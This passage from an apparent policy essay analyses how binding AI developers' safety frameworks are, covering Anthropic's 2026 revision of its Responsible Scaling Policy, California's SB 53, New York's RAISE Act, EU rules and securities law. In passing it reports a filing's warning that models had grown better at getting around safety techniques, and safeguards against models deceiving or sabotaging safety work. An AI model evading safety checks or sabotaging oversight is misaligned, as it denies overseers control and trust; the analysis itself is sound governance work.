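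Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it might have done anyway. A third replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A few hours after the post appeared, readers had given RogerDearnaley's defence 31 points and Archimedes's question 28.

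These doubts may be a delayed effect of the February revision. Schelling noted that people who back down from one commitment have more trouble getting others to believe the next one. But Anthropic's critics had many other reasons to be suspicious by then, and some would have doubted the delay anyway. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders can't see.

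The criticism might have helped cause the delay. Nolan noted that Amodei's essay came as criticism from the safety community was mounting. If Anthropic held back partly to regain that community's trust, the delay was part of the harm the company suffered from losing it, and the February revision may have contributed. But Amodei gave a different reason, and the company's new models may have been worrying enough to explain its caution.

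### Whether other developers followed

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and GovAI's analysts feared that some might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. There is no clear public example of a company doing so. OpenAI's clause about competitors is ten months older than version 3.0, so the revision can't have caused it.

Some of OpenAI's later conduct points the other way. According to The Straits Times, it halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. But this decision concerned particular models and does not show whether OpenAI's written promises became stronger or weaker.

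To measure Anthropic's influence, one would have to compare every developer's framework before and after February 2026 and separate the changes Anthropic influenced from those developers would have made anyway. That would be difficult even with a full record of the edits, because a company that follows a competitor's example need not admit it. Anthropic may also have influenced developers that had no framework yet. A developer writing its first one in 2026 could leave out a promise to pause, and there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

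### Companies that missed their climate targets

Emissions targets provide a larger sample of companies that made public promises and did not keep them. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for 2020 (*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Nature Climate Change, 2025). Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) let theirs disappear, so outsiders could not learn the outcome.

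The researchers found no significant stock market reaction when firms missed their targets, and no significant change in the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals about the environment. Yet firms' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

The climate study suggests that it would not be unusual if the revision did Anthropic little harm, but the cases differ too much for the study to be conclusive. Few people were watching any one firm's climate target, whereas hundreds of specialists had read the RSP and some had staked their reputations on it. Anthropic also announced its change, while most firms that abandoned a climate target did not. Both differences should make the reaction to Anthropic stronger. But the reaction could also be weaker, because Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose between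 pausing and breaking its word, whereas a firm that misses a target has already failed to do what it promised.

The researchers could also have missed a modest penalty because they had only 88 failures to study. A few firms whose customers or employees cared about the climate might have suffered a serious loss even if the average effect was small.

### How large the cost appears to have been

Anthropic lost the trust of some people who had defended it, and the revision gave its critics an argument that they were still using in November. No one has shown that the company also lost a customer, an investor, an employee or a fight over legislation because of the revision. The known losses look small compared with what Anthropic might have lost by keeping the promise, since Karnofsky thought a pause to improve security could last for years.

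The revision's largest unmeasured harm may be to promises that Anthropic has not made yet. Suppose an engineer thought Anthropic had a 50% chance of keeping a promise, and the revision lowered her estimate to 30%, below the 40% needed in the reliance game. She would stop relying on the company's promises, and Anthropic would get 1 instead of the 2 it gets when someone relies on a promise that it keeps. It would lose that point each time it made a promise it meant to keep. The loss would not appear in its accounts, and Anthropic might not notice it until it needed people to believe a promise.

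## Whether the law makes an amendable policy binding

The losses that followed Anthropic's revision depended on how people chose to respond, and few of them had much power to penalize the company. A law can penalize a developer for not following whichever version of its safety policy is in force. Such a law need not dictate the policy's contents or stop the developer from revising it.

### California's SB 53

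The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) takes this approach. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally.

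The law specifies which subjects a developer's policy must cover but lets the developer decide what the policy says about them. For example, a developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but could describe an approach in which it rarely uses any.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days after the change. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to notify any official. Anthropic's own amendment clause requires publication sooner, by the day a revision takes effect, but unlike the law, it doesn't require a justification.

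The law does not define a "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer is the first to judge whether it has to publish a change. The dispute over version 2.2 of the RSP shows how contentious that judgment can be.

The law also does not require the justification to be a good one. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that drops a safeguard to keep up with a rival would therefore take a legal risk if it claimed that the danger had shrunk. Karnofsky wanted the response to a revision to depend on the reason for it. The law achieves a small part of this, but it tests only whether the reason is honest.

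A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach might lead to many penalties, but even a hundred maximum penalties would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

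Legislators had considered stronger terms. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exception for good faith. An analysis for the California State Assembly explains that an earlier version also called for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own policies, but the final law has no such audits. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

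The law may do more to bind developers by protecting employees who report violations than by imposing fines. A developer cannot punish employees who work on the most serious safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. Breaking the framework breaks the law, so an engineer in this group who sees the company skip a required test can now report it to the attorney general with that protection.

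### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rule on amendments almost word for word. It requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

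New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the amended RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

New York's bill creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The office may require developers to send it their frameworks, so it could eventually receive every revision directly. But the bill gives it no power to reject a revision.

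In the European Union, the duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks comes from the AI Act itself. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out that duty, as GovAI notes. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories agree to record how and why they changed their framework, and to give the European Commission's AI Office the updated version within five business days of confirming it.

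The AI Office does not have to approve an update to a developer's framework in advance. But the Commission can ask whether the developer still meets the AI Act, and can order it to reduce a risk or restrict a model. A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework therefore still has the legal duty that the safeguard was meant to fulfil. In California, the duty to apply a particular safeguard comes from the developer's framework, so the duty ends when the developer removes the safeguard from the framework.

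| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must learn of a change | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Must the developer give reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can refuse the change | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can act if the developer falls short of the AI Act |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

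If Anthropic kept earning revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, a fine of 3% of that year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission could start imposing such fines in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

The American laws could also change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws might conflict with an executive order in which President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Developers can lobby for such changes. Calvin, of Encode AI, criticized Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

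### One developer breaks its policy and another amends it

Suppose two developers have each promised, in a safety framework, to have outside testers examine any model above a certain capability before releasing it. Each has such a model, and neither has had it tested. The first developer releases its model on 10 June anyway. The second removes the requirement from its framework on 9 June and releases its model the next day.

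| | Breaks its policy on 10 June | Amends it on 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Does it comply with its framework? | No | Yes, with the new version |
| What must it publish? | On release, a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside testers | The same summary, and by 9 July the new framework and its reasons |
| Highest penalty in California | $1 million per violation | None, if it publishes on time |
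| When can risk staff safely report it to the attorney general? | When they reasonably believe it broke the law | When they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger |

A truthful summary would also reveal the first developer's breach, and a false claim that it met its framework would probably be a second violation. The second developer can truthfully write that no outsiders tested the model and that its framework did not require them to. Readers might not see the new framework for another 29 days.

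The law has still changed the developer's choice, because it makes a quiet breach less attractive. Suppose a developer would lose 150 if outsiders discovered a breach and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, so its expected loss is 30. If it would lose 40 by amending the policy openly, it expects to lose less by breaching quietly, and it will keep the promise only when it would gain less than 30 by abandoning it. If legal protection for employees doubles the chance of discovery, the expected loss from a breach rises to 60. The developer would then lose less by amending, and it will keep the promise unless it would gain more than 40 by abandoning it.

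A larger fine for a breach would not make the promise hold beyond that point. To do that, a law would have to make the amendment itself slower, riskier or more expensive.

### The allegation against OpenAI

A developer can also keep the text and dispute what it means. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had not put them in place.

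OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that this model could not. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the allegation is not known to have led to a penalty.

The dispute resembles what Schelling called casuistry, in which someone escapes a commitment by reinterpreting it. OpenAI may have honestly described what it meant. But if a developer's later explanation settles what an ambiguous promise required, the developer never has to amend the promise or publish a justification for changing it. A court could prevent this by asking how an ordinary reader would have understood the text before the release. But only the attorney general can bring such a case, so a watchdog group can do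 no more than complain, even if it is certain it is right.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic has written a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and says the company handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". If only the second document counts under SB 53, the attorney general cannot penalize Anthropic simply for breaking the RSP.

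In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, SB 53 was already in force. If the RSP is not the framework that SB 53 requires, the law did not require Anthropic to publish or justify this or any other amendment to it, though Anthropic did both in this case.

The two documents do serve different purposes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence. A model's cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage could therefore meet SB 53's definition without being the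 kind of disaster the RSP is about. Putting both definitions in one policy could make it harder to follow.

Calvin takes a less favourable view. Mowshowitz reports that he told Amodei that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative framework of this kind, and that the framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Regardless of the framework, SB 53 requires Anthropic to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state keeps these summaries confidential, and submitting them doesn't oblige Anthropic to limit that use.

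If Calvin is right about the content, this shows a risk of making safety promises binding by law. A developer that expects a penalty for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, or to put its more ambitious promises in a document the law does not cover. Much of the RSP would then remain as easy to revise as it was before the law passed.

The attorney general might still be able to enforce the RSP by arguing that it is a frontier AI framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is a fair description of much of the RSP. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework from each developer and that it has designated another document. But Anthropic also says the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", so it isn't obvious whether the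 RSP counts as a framework.

The other option would be to use the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that it was following the RSP while knowingly ignoring part of it, the announcement could break the law even if the RSP is not its legal framework. Amending the RSP openly would again be legal, since Anthropic would be telling the truth about what it had changed.

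### Securities law

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can sue if the company misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. They could claim far more than a state fine, since even a small fall in Anthropic's share price costs its investors billions of dollars.

American courts distinguish statements that people can check from statements of hope. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct, which he had publicly championed. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them. It reasoned that a code of ethics expresses a company's aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone follows it. The court also gave weight to the fact that public companies are effectively required to adopt such codes.

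A case against the coal company Massey Energy turned out differently. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about safety, partly by publishing injury rates that were too low. In 2012, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed. An injury rate is either accurate or not, but a terrible accident doesn't show that a company was insincere when it said it aspired to safety.

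By this standard, Anthropic would take a greater legal risk by falsely stating that it had shared a full Risk Report with at least 200 employees than by missing a goal in its non-binding Roadmap. The Hewlett-Packard ruling could also help developers in a way California's legislators may not have intended. Because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, a court might treat the framework's general promises like those in a mandatory code of ethics.

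Investors also knew from Anthropic's amended prospectus that the company was considering revising the RSP. Mowshowitz concluded from the original filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, the company delayed its next model on its own, so it was willing to do more than he had concluded.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Investors who bought shares after reading the filing would have trouble claiming that they expected fixed policies and well-understood models.

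A sincere promise does not become a false statement because the company later changes its mind. Shareholders might have a strong case against a developer that secretly broke its policy while claiming to follow it, but usually not against one that announced a revision. They also need to have lost money, so if a developer dropped a safety promise and its share price rose, shareholders would have nothing to recover, even if the decision put other people in great danger.

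Investors may disagree about whether a developer should keep its safety promises. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged them to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A shareholder worried about a catastrophe might want it to, while one who plans to sell next month might not.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its shareholders one more way to sue. It says in its prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have been enough, which a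 safety organization with a rich donor could afford. But Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise to pause would probably meet that sound-judgment standard.

### Designs closer to Schelling's standard

A legislature could write into law limits like those that kept Halliburton's arbitration programme enforceable. It could require developers to give notice before loosening a policy, and keep the old rule for any model that had already reached the relevant threshold. The developer in the earlier example could then not have escaped its testing requirement on 9 June. The notice requirement would also have to apply to its own removal. Otherwise, a developer that had adopted it voluntarily could delete the waiting period one day and the safeguard the next.

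The main objection is that some rules need to change quickly. A required safeguard might turn out to have a flaw that attackers can exploit, or a required test might prove dangerous. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but a developer facing a costly delay might be too ready to decide that there is an emergency. Someone would also have to decide which revisions loosen a policy, which is hard when a revision loosens some parts and tightens others.

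A veto held by an outside body would address both problems, because that body could approve an urgent correction the same day and refuse a change that weakened the policy. The LTBT is an obvious candidate at Anthropic, though the veto would be harder to remove from the company's charter than from the RSP, which the Board can amend. Even then, a body outside the company's control, such as a government agency, would be closer to Schelling's standard, but neither California nor New York has given an agency that power.

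Karnofsky's worry about unreasonable outside reviewers applies more strongly to a veto than to a review. A cautious official might reject a good revision because nobody gets blamed for leaving an old rule in place. If a developer needed permission to weaken a promise, it would also have a strong reason to make only promises it was sure it could keep. To prevent this, the law would have to set minimum safeguards, and the regulator would then be writing much of the policy itself.

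A developer could also gain what Schelling called the power to accept a commitment by signing a contract with someone who can sue. For example, it could agree to pay a safety organization $5 billion if it released a model without the promised safeguards, regardless of its policy at the time. As with the bet on the house, the sum would have to exceed whatever the developer could gain by breaking the agreement. The organization could still let the developer out of the contract, perhaps in exchange for a donation, so the developer might sign with several organizations that disagree with one another.

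American courts generally won't enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. A safety organization would struggle to show any loss, let alone $5 billion. An insurer could more easily show a loss, and might make its cover depend on the developer keeping certain safeguards. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

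A developer could also make a safety promise to its lenders and agree to pay them more interest if it broke the promise. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target, and it had to pay the higher rate after missing its target for 2023. On $10 billion of debt, the same increase would cost a developer $25 million a year, which Anthropic earns in a little over three hours. The increase would have to be far larger to make keeping an expensive promise worthwhile, and the lenders would make more money if the developer broke its word.
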